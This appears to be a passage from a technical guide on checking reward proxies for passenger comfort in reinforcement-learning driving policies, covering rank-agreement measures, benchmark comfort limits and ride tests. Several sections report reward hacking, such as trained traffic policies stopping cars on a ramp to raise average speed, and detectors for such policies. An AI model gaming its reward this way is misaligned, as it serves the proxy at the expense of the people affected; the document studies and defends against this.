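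A larger sample can hide the fault. Suppose the designer collects 1,000 drives, of which ten include a close pass. If the formula places those ten above all the others but ranks everything else correctly, tau is 0.96, which looks excellent even though every comparison between a close pass and an ordinary drive is wrong. Training could then make close passes common because the formula scores them so highly.

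Calculating tau separately for each type of manoeuvre would not catch this, because the formula may rank close passes correctly among themselves. It is better to compare each rare manoeuvre with ordinary drives, then check one by one the pairs that the formula orders wrongly and whose ratings differ most.

Differences between passengers can also distort the result. *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State* found that comfort while speeding up was related to susceptibility to motion sickness as well as to acceleration and jerk. If the most susceptible passengers happen to ride in the harshest drives, the formula will seem to predict comfort better than it does. Ranking each passenger's drives separately and averaging the results avoids this.

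Designers can also collect pairwise choices instead of ratings. *Toward better drivability* used the choice model described in the previous section to turn preferences among acceleration profiles for electric cars into scores. It then compared the scores with measurements such as maximum jerk and the time taken to reach it.

### What tests of complete driving scores have found

Most comparisons with human judgement so far have tested complete driving scores, in which comfort is one part. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested EPDMS, a widely used score that combines rules on collisions, lanes, progress and comfort. EPDMS was higher for the trajectory people preferred in only 56.5% of 862 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If there were no ties, this corresponds to a tau of about 0.13.

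The pairs were unusually hard because *DriveCritic* (2025) collected ambiguous scenes to expose weaknesses in such rules. A language model first labelled the preferences, and people then verified them. The result is weak evidence about easy cases, but it suggests that fixed rules are unreliable when the right choice depends on the situation.

Sun and colleagues also searched recordings of human driving for moments that scored badly on the rules, and asked people whether the driving was reasonable. Of 33,577 two-second clips, people judged only 15.3% to be failures. The researchers give an emergency stop as one example of driving that can be reasonable despite a poor comfort score. But people judging a recording feel no forces, and reasonable driving can still be uncomfortable. The emergency stop may deserve its poor comfort score, as long as the whole reward still favours stopping.

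Chang and colleagues' rules agreed with human preferences on about 81% of pairs. The researchers attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, since a typical annotator agreed with the combined preference only about 84% of the time. A formula could in principle match the combined preference on every pair, but when annotators are almost evenly split, that preference depends partly on who took part.

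Their test left out comfort because of limitations in the data. They propose separate comfort rules for longitudinal acceleration, lateral acceleration and jerk, each added up over the drive. The longitudinal rule would give the soft and hard stops above the same score, but the jerk rule would correctly rank the hard stop as worse. They tested two ways of scoring the gap to other vehicles, by the worst shortfall and by the sum of all shortfalls. Switching between them changed only six preferences, but using a different definition of driving on the correct side of the road changed 69.

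### Why ordinary driving is a weak test

A formula can agree well with ratings of ordinary driving and still fail on a trained policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this into their definition of a proxy. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy:

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true reward − its mean) / its standard deviation], with r > 0

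Every average in the formula covers only situations and actions that occur under the base policy. If no recorded driver passes a cyclist at half a metre, r is the same whether passengers would hate that pass or not mind it.

Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a traffic simulator where a few automated cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true goal was to shorten total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Under a model of human driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained a policy to maximise average speed, the correlation no longer held, and total commuting time was longer than under the human model. The same happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and with a language model.

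A useful measurement can also look worthless in recordings of ordinary driving. In the Leeds simulator, longitudinal acceleration had no detectable effect on comfort, probably because the route contained no sudden braking. If a designer dropped the acceleration penalty for that reason, the policy could brake hard without any comfort penalty.

The sample should therefore include driving that people normally avoid. A professional driver on a closed track can follow too closely, brake late, sway slowly or pass a dummy cyclist at half a metre, while passengers rate each manoeuvre. Some driving is too violent to stage, such as the PufferDrive policy's jerk at 46 times its limit. The designer can instead invent pairs that compare such a ride with a smooth one, since no passenger is needed to confirm which is worse.

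Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that software that generates critical traffic scenes could be a first step towards automatic checks. It could find situations in which two formulas rank the same drives differently, but people would still have to judge which ranking was right.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Some measures compare one reward formula with another. EPIC, a distance between reward functions, is an example, but using it to validate a proxy requires a known true reward, which nobody has for comfort. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, needs only human preferences between drives. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

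σ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X₀) · (P + Q + Y₀) )

P is the number of pairs of drives that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. To get these counts, the designer collects the person's preferences, computes each drive's return with the planned discount factor, and tallies the pairs.

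For the six drives above, squared acceleration produces no ties, so its coefficient is again 0.47. Absolute acceleration ranks eight pairs correctly and six wrongly, and ties the gentle and hard stops, so its coefficient is 2 / √(15 × 14), or 0.14. Squared acceleration is clearly the better formula on these drives, but neither detects the close pass.

The coefficient can also cover uncertain outcomes, which the reward ranks by their average return. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a successful drive scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six comparisons, which gives a coefficient of 0.67, even though this reward scores driving higher than staying parked until the risk of a crash reaches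 one in six. The designer should therefore check which pairs are ranked wrongly as well as the coefficient.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. One mathematically safe form of reward shaping also leaves it unchanged, as long as the drives in each pair start from the same situation. Muslimani and colleagues proved both results for tasks that continue indefinitely.

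One recommendation is to choose drives that differ clearly in behaviour, for example by taking them from policies partly trained on different rewards. In a small grid world where an agent looks for food and water, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200. Real traffic is much more varied, so 12 drives would probably miss many manoeuvres.

The researchers tested the coefficient's usefulness in the same grid world. Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience repeatedly chose between two reward functions, aiming to match an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time with only the formulas and the ranked trajectories, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% with a chart comparing the rankings. Reported workload fell from 3.2 to below 2 on a seven-point scale.

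The expert's ranking was computed from the task's own performance score, not given by a person, so it lacked the inconsistencies that passengers' ratings would have. The study also did not count the time needed to produce a ranking, and producing one for comfort would mean organising test rides.

A second study came closer to a designer's real work. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. This time, one of the researchers had judged the example landings. Policies trained with the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six participants who saw the coefficient and 20% of the time for the five who did not. With such small groups, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was still laborious, and participants made an average of 44 adjustments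 with the coefficient and 50 without it.

The researchers then replaced the count of correct and incorrect pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns, so that a computer could adjust the reward to raise the coefficient. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this method captured different driving styles more distinctly than the usual method of learning from preferences.

Once a person or a program tunes the weights to raise the coefficient, the coefficient becomes a target. The designer should then calculate its final value on passengers, roads and manoeuvres not used in the tuning, as with a fitted comfort model.

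The number of preferences matters too. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used 400 preferences to test how well the coefficient predicted which trained policies people would prefer. The coefficient became reliable only above a certain number of preferences. The main experiments had collected ten per round for at most four rounds, so the researchers concluded that the coefficient had probably contributed little to their results.

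## Checking the proxy once a policy has been trained on it

A formula can rank recorded drives almost perfectly and still fail once a policy trains on it, because training favours whichever drives score best. In the previous section's set of 1,000 recorded drives, the formula wrongly ranked ten drives with close passes above all the others. A drive picked at random from that set includes a close pass 1% of the time, but the best-scoring of ten random drives includes one about 10% of the time, the best of 100 about 63%, and the best of 500 about 99%. Training compares far more than 500 drives, and it also produces kinds of driving that nobody has recorded or rated.

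### What happened when policies became more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic study of how this failure develops. They chose four simulated tasks whose true objective they could calculate, and wrote nine flawed versions of the reward across them. They trained policies on the flawed rewards and scored the policies on the true objective, then repeated this with larger neural networks, the largest at least a hundred times the original size.

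| Task and true objective | Alteration | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic: short commutes, little acceleration | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Motorway traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Motorway traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Motorway traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
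| COVID rules: low economic, health and political costs | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID rules | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game: points, smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood sugar: low cost to the patient | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The acceleration term in the traffic task represented carbon emissions, but a comfort penalty could take the same form. In one version of the task, cars join a motorway from a ramp. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the policy sets the acceleration of the rest. When average speed replaced commute time in the reward, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the far more numerous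 cars on the motorway no longer had to brake for merging cars, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. An acceleration penalty would not have discouraged this, because a stopped car incurs no penalty.

The change from merging to stopping was abrupt. Pan and colleagues found sudden drops of this kind with four of the nine rewards, so good results from a small network are weak evidence that a larger one will also do well.

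Underweighting acceleration did no harm as the networks grew. This is one result from one simulator, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which quadrupling the weight on time only doubled the optimal accelerations. Penalising the wrong quantity can reward a different kind of driving, rather than just shifting the trade-off between travel time and comfort as a wrong weight does.

In Riverraid, the altered reward put too little weight on smooth movement. It and the true reward rose together at first, but with longer training the true reward fell while the altered one kept rising. Enlarging the network had caused no such fall. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy choose its acceleration in smaller steps, the true reward also fell, while the altered reward stayed about the same. A designer who gives a tested policy finer control of the brakes should therefore test it again.

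The correlation between the altered and true rewards was a poor warning sign that the true reward had fallen. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs of each policy, once very early in training and once when the policy's altered reward was highest. The correlation was lower after training but still clearly positive in most cases, including some where the true reward had fallen. It was negative only in the merging task with average speed.

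Researchers have also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. A detector that scored policies at random would rate a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 50% of the time. On the merging task with average speed, the three detectors did so between 53% and 71% of the time. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so these detectors can flag a policy for a ride test but can't replace the test.

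The same failure can occur with rewards fitted to people's judgements. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of what people accept and an irrelevant feature correlated with it in the data. It constructs a simple case in which the reward looks predictive, yet training on it lowers the true acceptance rate. In a fitted comfort model, the irrelevant feature might be steady speed, which is associated with comfort on empty roads but can also occur during a close pass.

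### Keeping the policy near a reference

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, as described in the previous section. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy then does worse than the reference:

J(trained policy, true reward) < J(reference policy, true reward)

where J is the average return. If the reference is ordinary human driving, a policy counts as hacking its comfort penalty when passengers are less comfortable than they would be with a human driver. A policy that is merely less comfortable than it could have been does not count.

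Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the reference:

maximise J(trained policy, proxy) − λ · √χ²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. If μ is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, then

χ² = average of (μ_trained / μ_reference − 1)

over everything the trained policy does. Suppose human drivers spend 1% of their time within a metre and a half of a cyclist and the policy spends 2%. This difference by itself makes √χ² about 0.1. If human drivers spend 0.1% of their time there and the policy spends 10%, it is about 3.1. The penalty therefore tolerates small changes in common behaviour but rises steeply when the policy makes a habit of something rare.

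Developers of language models usually apply a simpler penalty, which compares only the choice of action at each step. In driving, small differences in action can add up. A car that drifts sideways by 5 cm every second is steering almost exactly as a human would, but after ten seconds it is half a metre closer to a cyclist. Comparing where the cars end up detects this accumulated drift.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on the motorway task from Pan and colleagues, with average speed as the proxy. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time, so values closer to zero are better.

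| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Reference (a model of human driving) | −2.28 |
| Average speed, with a penalty on different actions | −1.33 to −1.29 |
| Average speed, with the χ² penalty on time shares | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty gave a result 25 times worse than the reference policy's. With the χ² penalty, commuting time was roughly half the reference policy's, and the improvement was more than four-fifths of what training on the true reward achieved. The χ² result uses the best value of λ, the penalty's weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they knew the true reward. A designer working on comfort would need passenger ratings to choose λ this way.

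They also prove a lower bound on the improvement. With r as the correlation under the reference, and both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²)

The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², and the bound guarantees an improvement only if the policy turns enough of its departure into a better proxy score. The eight measurements in the Leeds simulator explained 11% of the variation in comfort, a correlation of 0.33. If a step-by-step comfort penalty did no better, the bound would guarantee an improvement only when the proxy gain was at least 94% of its maximum. With a correlation of 0.9, 44% would be enough. The bound is therefore of little practical use for a weak comfort formula, although the penalty may still help.

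Human driving is an imperfect reference for comfort. Passengers rejected braking copied from a manual driver in one of the studies described earlier, and the students in Basu's experiment wanted a more defensive style than their own. The χ² penalty applies to any departure from the reference, so it would discourage a policy from driving more gently than people do as well as more harshly. Recordings of a professional chauffeur, or of drivers whose passengers gave high ratings, would be a better reference.

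The reference must also include emergencies. If training contains many sudden hazards and the recordings contain almost none, hard braking looks like a large departure from the reference and the penalty discourages it. The simplest solution is to run a model of the reference driver through the same simulated scenes as the policy. The description of each scene must also include the distance to cyclists and other road users, because differences in anything it omits won't show up in the comparison.

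### The comfort limits in planning benchmarks

Few developers test comfort on passengers. Most report the comfort score from a shared benchmark, and most of these scores are based on nuPlan's. *NuPlan* (2021) originally proposed measuring jerk, acceleration, steering rate and oscillation, and comparing jerk and acceleration with those of human drivers. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) scores comfort as pass or fail, and exceeding any one limit gives a zero. The paper describes the scoring as an initial proposal, tuned by hand for nuPlan's data and simulator.

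*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) traces the limits to recordings of expert driving, so the limits describe what drivers do rather than what passengers like. Two later benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, use the same limits. NAVSIM scores four-second plans in recorded scenes, and Bench2Drive runs in CARLA. *SimLingo* (2025), which presents a driving system tested on Bench2Drive, lists the limits. The last column gives the level above which participants in the Delft simulator called a push "terrible".

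| Quantity | Benchmark limit | "Terrible" above |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² | 2.12 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² | 2.02 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ | no limit found |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ | no limit found |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s | not tested |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² | not tested |

The benchmarks allow twice the braking and 2.6 times the lateral acceleration that the Delft participants called terrible. Passengers who can see the road would probably accept more than those participants did, but the limits still only rule out extreme driving. NuPlan also smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and calculates jerk over 1.5 seconds, which flattens short jolts before the limits are applied.

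The yaw-rate limit has almost no effect. In steady cornering, a car exceeds it before the lateral acceleration limit only at speeds below 5.1 m/s and on a radius under 5.4 m, which is roughly a U-turn with the steering wheel near full lock. At 14 m/s, turning at the yaw-rate limit of 0.95 rad/s would produce a lateral acceleration of 13 m/s².

Human drivers normally stay well inside the limits. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each drive came to its nearest limit on a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes. Recorded human drivers and two versions of a learned planner reached about a third of that limit on average. A planner could therefore brake almost three times as hard as usual without losing a point.

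The limits suit some traffic better than others. *Shift & Drift* (2026) applied nuPlan's default limits to a new set of scenes with different traffic, and the recorded human drivers' overall score dropped from about 90 to 65. Most of the drop came from false safety violations rather than comfort, but the benchmark also raised the limit on longitudinal jerk from 4.13 to 6.0 m/s³.

### Whether the scores still separate planners

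In NAVSIM, the comfort test hardly separates planners. Zhu and colleagues found 410 failures in 291,504 tests, or 0.14%. One of the six checks cannot fail, because the simulated vehicle model always outputs a lateral acceleration of zero. The test therefore lacks the penalty for uncomfortable cornering, which is the best-supported part of a motion-based comfort measure.

NAVSIM also scores the motion after a simulated controller has followed the plan and smoothed it. The planner ReCogDrive first learned to imitate human drivers and then trained on the benchmark score by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the smaller version's plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak after the controller rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². A car whose controller followed the plan more closely would give its passengers a rougher ride.

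The choice of controller can reverse the benefit of training. Zhu and colleagues tested several planners in four-second drives, with a new plan every half-second. With the smoothing controller, reinforcement learning raised the overall score of a planner called Qwen-Drive by 0.136. When the car followed each plan exactly, the same training lowered the score by 0.388, and the number of drives that left the road rose from 26 to 111. These are overall scores, but comfort results may depend just as much on the controller.

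Zhu and colleagues tested the planner Plan-R1 on nuPlan before and after reinforcement learning. Its overall score rose by 0.034 in recorded traffic and by 0.067 in traffic that reacted to the car. The average peak of longitudinal jerk also rose, by 0.14 and 0.21 m/s³ respectively, while the yes-or-no comfort score barely changed. The ride became slightly harsher as the overall score improved, though few passengers would notice the difference.

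NAVSIM's second version adds a stricter test called extended comfort, which compares the motion in two successive plans. A planner fails if, for example, the root-mean-square difference between the plans' accelerations exceeds 0.7 m/s². Planners do score differently on this test. After reinforcement learning, the pass rate on recorded scenes fell from 76% to 33% for the smaller ReCogDrive, from 77% to 20% for the larger one and from 81% to 34% for Qwen-Drive. It rose from 60% to 65% for a fourth planner, NoRD, which chooses from a fixed set of human trajectories.

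*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Its new method of choosing speeds raised a planner's overall score from 31.9 to 38.0, but extended comfort on recorded scenes fell from 76.4 to 37.8. Extended comfort is closer to a measure of predictability than of physical comfort, because it penalises a planner that keeps revising how hard to brake. Whether passengers notice those revisions depends on how much of them the controller passes on to the car's motion.

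### A comfort score that rewarded standing still

Bench2Drive splits each drive into one-second pieces and scores comfort as the share of pieces in which the car stays within every limit. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested eight driving systems on the benchmark's 220 routes and found that the official comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time the car stood still.

Programming errors caused part of the problem. CARLA logs 20 readings a second, but the code was written for ten, which doubled every jerk value. The code also compared yaw rates in degrees with limits in radians. A car travelling at 14 m/s therefore exceeded the yaw-rate limit in any bend tighter than about 840 m in radius, where the lateral acceleration is only 0.23 m/s². The car passed during every second at a standstill but failed during almost every second of real driving.

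Correcting the code reduced the correlation with standing still only to 0.66, because every second that a car was stuck continued to count as comfortable. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore divided each route into 100 segments of equal length and measured the share that the car covered comfortably. This reduced the correlation to 0.06.

| System | Official comfort | Time standing still | Comfort by distance | Driving score |
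|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 46.0 | 47.6% | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 39.3 | 45.7% | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 31.7 | 32.2% | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 22.8 | 24.8% | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| PDM-Lite | 22.8 | 20.4% | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.6 | 19.8% | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| Orion | 14.8 | 23.1% | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.8 | 7.1% | 50.3 | 87.2 |

The official score ranked VAD the most comfortable system and Orion the second least comfortable, but by distance Orion ranked first and VAD fifth. Faster systems tended to be less comfortable by the new measure (a correlation of −0.69), but at the same speed comfort and the driving score showed no detectable conflict. With only eight systems, a moderate conflict could easily go undetected.

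CaRL, by Jaeger and colleagues, was the only one of the eight systems trained by reinforcement learning, and it was the most comfortable for its speed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues say that its reward contains no comfort term, but this is hard to reconcile with Jaeger and colleagues' own description, in which discomfort reduces the reward. The result is therefore poor evidence that smooth driving emerges without a penalty for discomfort.

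Counting by distance can understate a jolt just before the car comes to rest. The divisions are only a metre or two long, so the jolt spoils only one of them, however unpleasant it is. Nobody has compared either version of the score with passengers' ratings. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues checked their version against speed, assuming that faster driving is less comfortable.

### The circular test

A policy trained to reduce acceleration will usually do so, even if passengers find the ride uncomfortable. Low acceleration therefore shows that training worked, but using it as evidence of comfort is circular, because it was also the training target.

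Abdellah, Ghoniemy and Hegaze (2025), in *Optimizing ride comfort through deep reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicle control*, report a 44.34% reduction in acceleration as evidence of a more comfortable ride. They did not ask any passengers. The car drove in CARLA, and its reward was

R = −(vertical acceleration + longitudinal jerk + lateral jerk + steering)

with equal weights. They compared it with two older rewards that mainly pay for forward speed.

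The new reward contains nothing for progress, so a parked car gets the best possible score. The article gives no speeds or distances for the trained policies, and the lower acceleration may have come from slower driving. The article also doesn't make clear whether the 44.34% refers to acceleration as a whole or to vertical acceleration, which the reward penalised directly. The choice of penalties is also odd, because Abdellah and colleagues correctly summarise the Delft finding that higher jerk went with slightly less discomfort, yet devote two of their four terms to reducing jerk.

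They also present the new policy's higher return as proof that it drives better, but returns from different reward formulas are not comparable. Multiplying a reward by ten makes the return ten times as large without changing which policy is best.

Even a genuine 44% reduction could improve a passenger's comfort a lot or very little, depending on the starting acceleration. On the Delft scale, cutting the peak acceleration of a push from 2.0 to 1.1 m/s² would improve the rating by about two steps out of seven, while cutting it from 0.3 to 0.17 m/s² would improve it by only about 0.3 steps.

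The simplest way to avoid circular evaluation is to judge the policy on a measure it was not trained on. A policy penalised for acceleration could be scored on its distance from cyclists or its motion sickness dose, and compared with another policy at the same average speed. This takes almost no extra work in simulation and can reveal a fault, but only passengers can confirm that the ride is comfortable.

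### A procedure for ride tests

The designer starts by saving copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Early checkpoints should be closer together, for example after 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 million steps, because driving usually changes fastest at the beginning. The designer saves more checkpoints than the passengers will ride in, so that if ratings drop sharply between two of them, one saved in between can be tested too.

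Passengers then ride with several checkpoints over the same route, in random order and without knowing which is which. One ride should have a skilled human driver, hidden behind a screen, as the reference for Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Under that definition, a checkpoint fails if passengers like it less than the human driver, whatever its penalty. Checkpoints that are unsafe on a road can run on a closed track or a moving simulator, and the most violent can be judged without passengers.

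The test by Devriendt and colleagues is a useful template. Their 23 passengers first answered questions about their driving experience, susceptibility to motion sickness and current stress. A second car repeated its manoeuvres under cruise control so that every passenger met the same traffic. Passengers filled in a questionnaire after every three laps, with one lap in each driving style, so their answers could not be used to compare the styles. In a checkpoint test, passengers should rate every ride, including whether the car felt too slow.

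The number of passengers determines how small a change the test can detect. Suppose the difference between one person's ratings of two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on an 11-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one point at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 18 passengers. For half a point, it needs about 71. With 23 passengers, it can reliably detect differences of about 0.9 points or more.

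The designer plots the ratings against the proxy score and adds at least one measure the policy was not trained on. The figures below are invented.

| Training steps (millions) | Comfort penalty per km | Average rating (0 to 10) | Cyclists passed with less than 1 m to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 4.8 | 2% |
| 200 | 35 | 6.1 | 2% |
| 500 | 22 | 7.2 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 6.9 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 5.7 | 24% |

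The penalty improves throughout, but the ratings stop improving after 500 million steps. The fall from 7.2 to 6.9 could be chance. With 23 passengers, the further fall to 5.7 is too large to dismiss as chance, and the last column suggests a cause. The designer should stop at 500 million steps and confirm the choice with new passengers, because the highest of several noisy averages is probably a little higher than the true average.

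A robotaxi company could run a larger and cheaper test by randomly assigning two versions of its software to ordinary trips. Each passenger would rate only one ride, so differences between people would add noise. If ratings had a standard deviation of two points, detecting a 0.2-point difference in average rating would take about 1,600 rated trips per version. No service seems to have published ride ratings by software version.

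When the proxy doesn't match the ratings, the designer should change the formula only to fix a fault that can be stated as a pair of drives in the wrong order. Here, the formula scores a close pass above a wide one. The designer can add that pair to the preference-order test, write a penalty for closeness, check that it corrects the order and train again. Adjusting the weights until the next policy feels better is the trial and error that Knox and colleagues warn against, and it gradually fits the reward to one group of passengers and one route.

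Once the reward includes the distance to cyclists, that distance is no longer an independent measure, so the next test needs a different one, such as the time headway to the car in front. If the ratings fall and nobody can say what is wrong, the designer should keep the formula and use the last checkpoint from before they fell.
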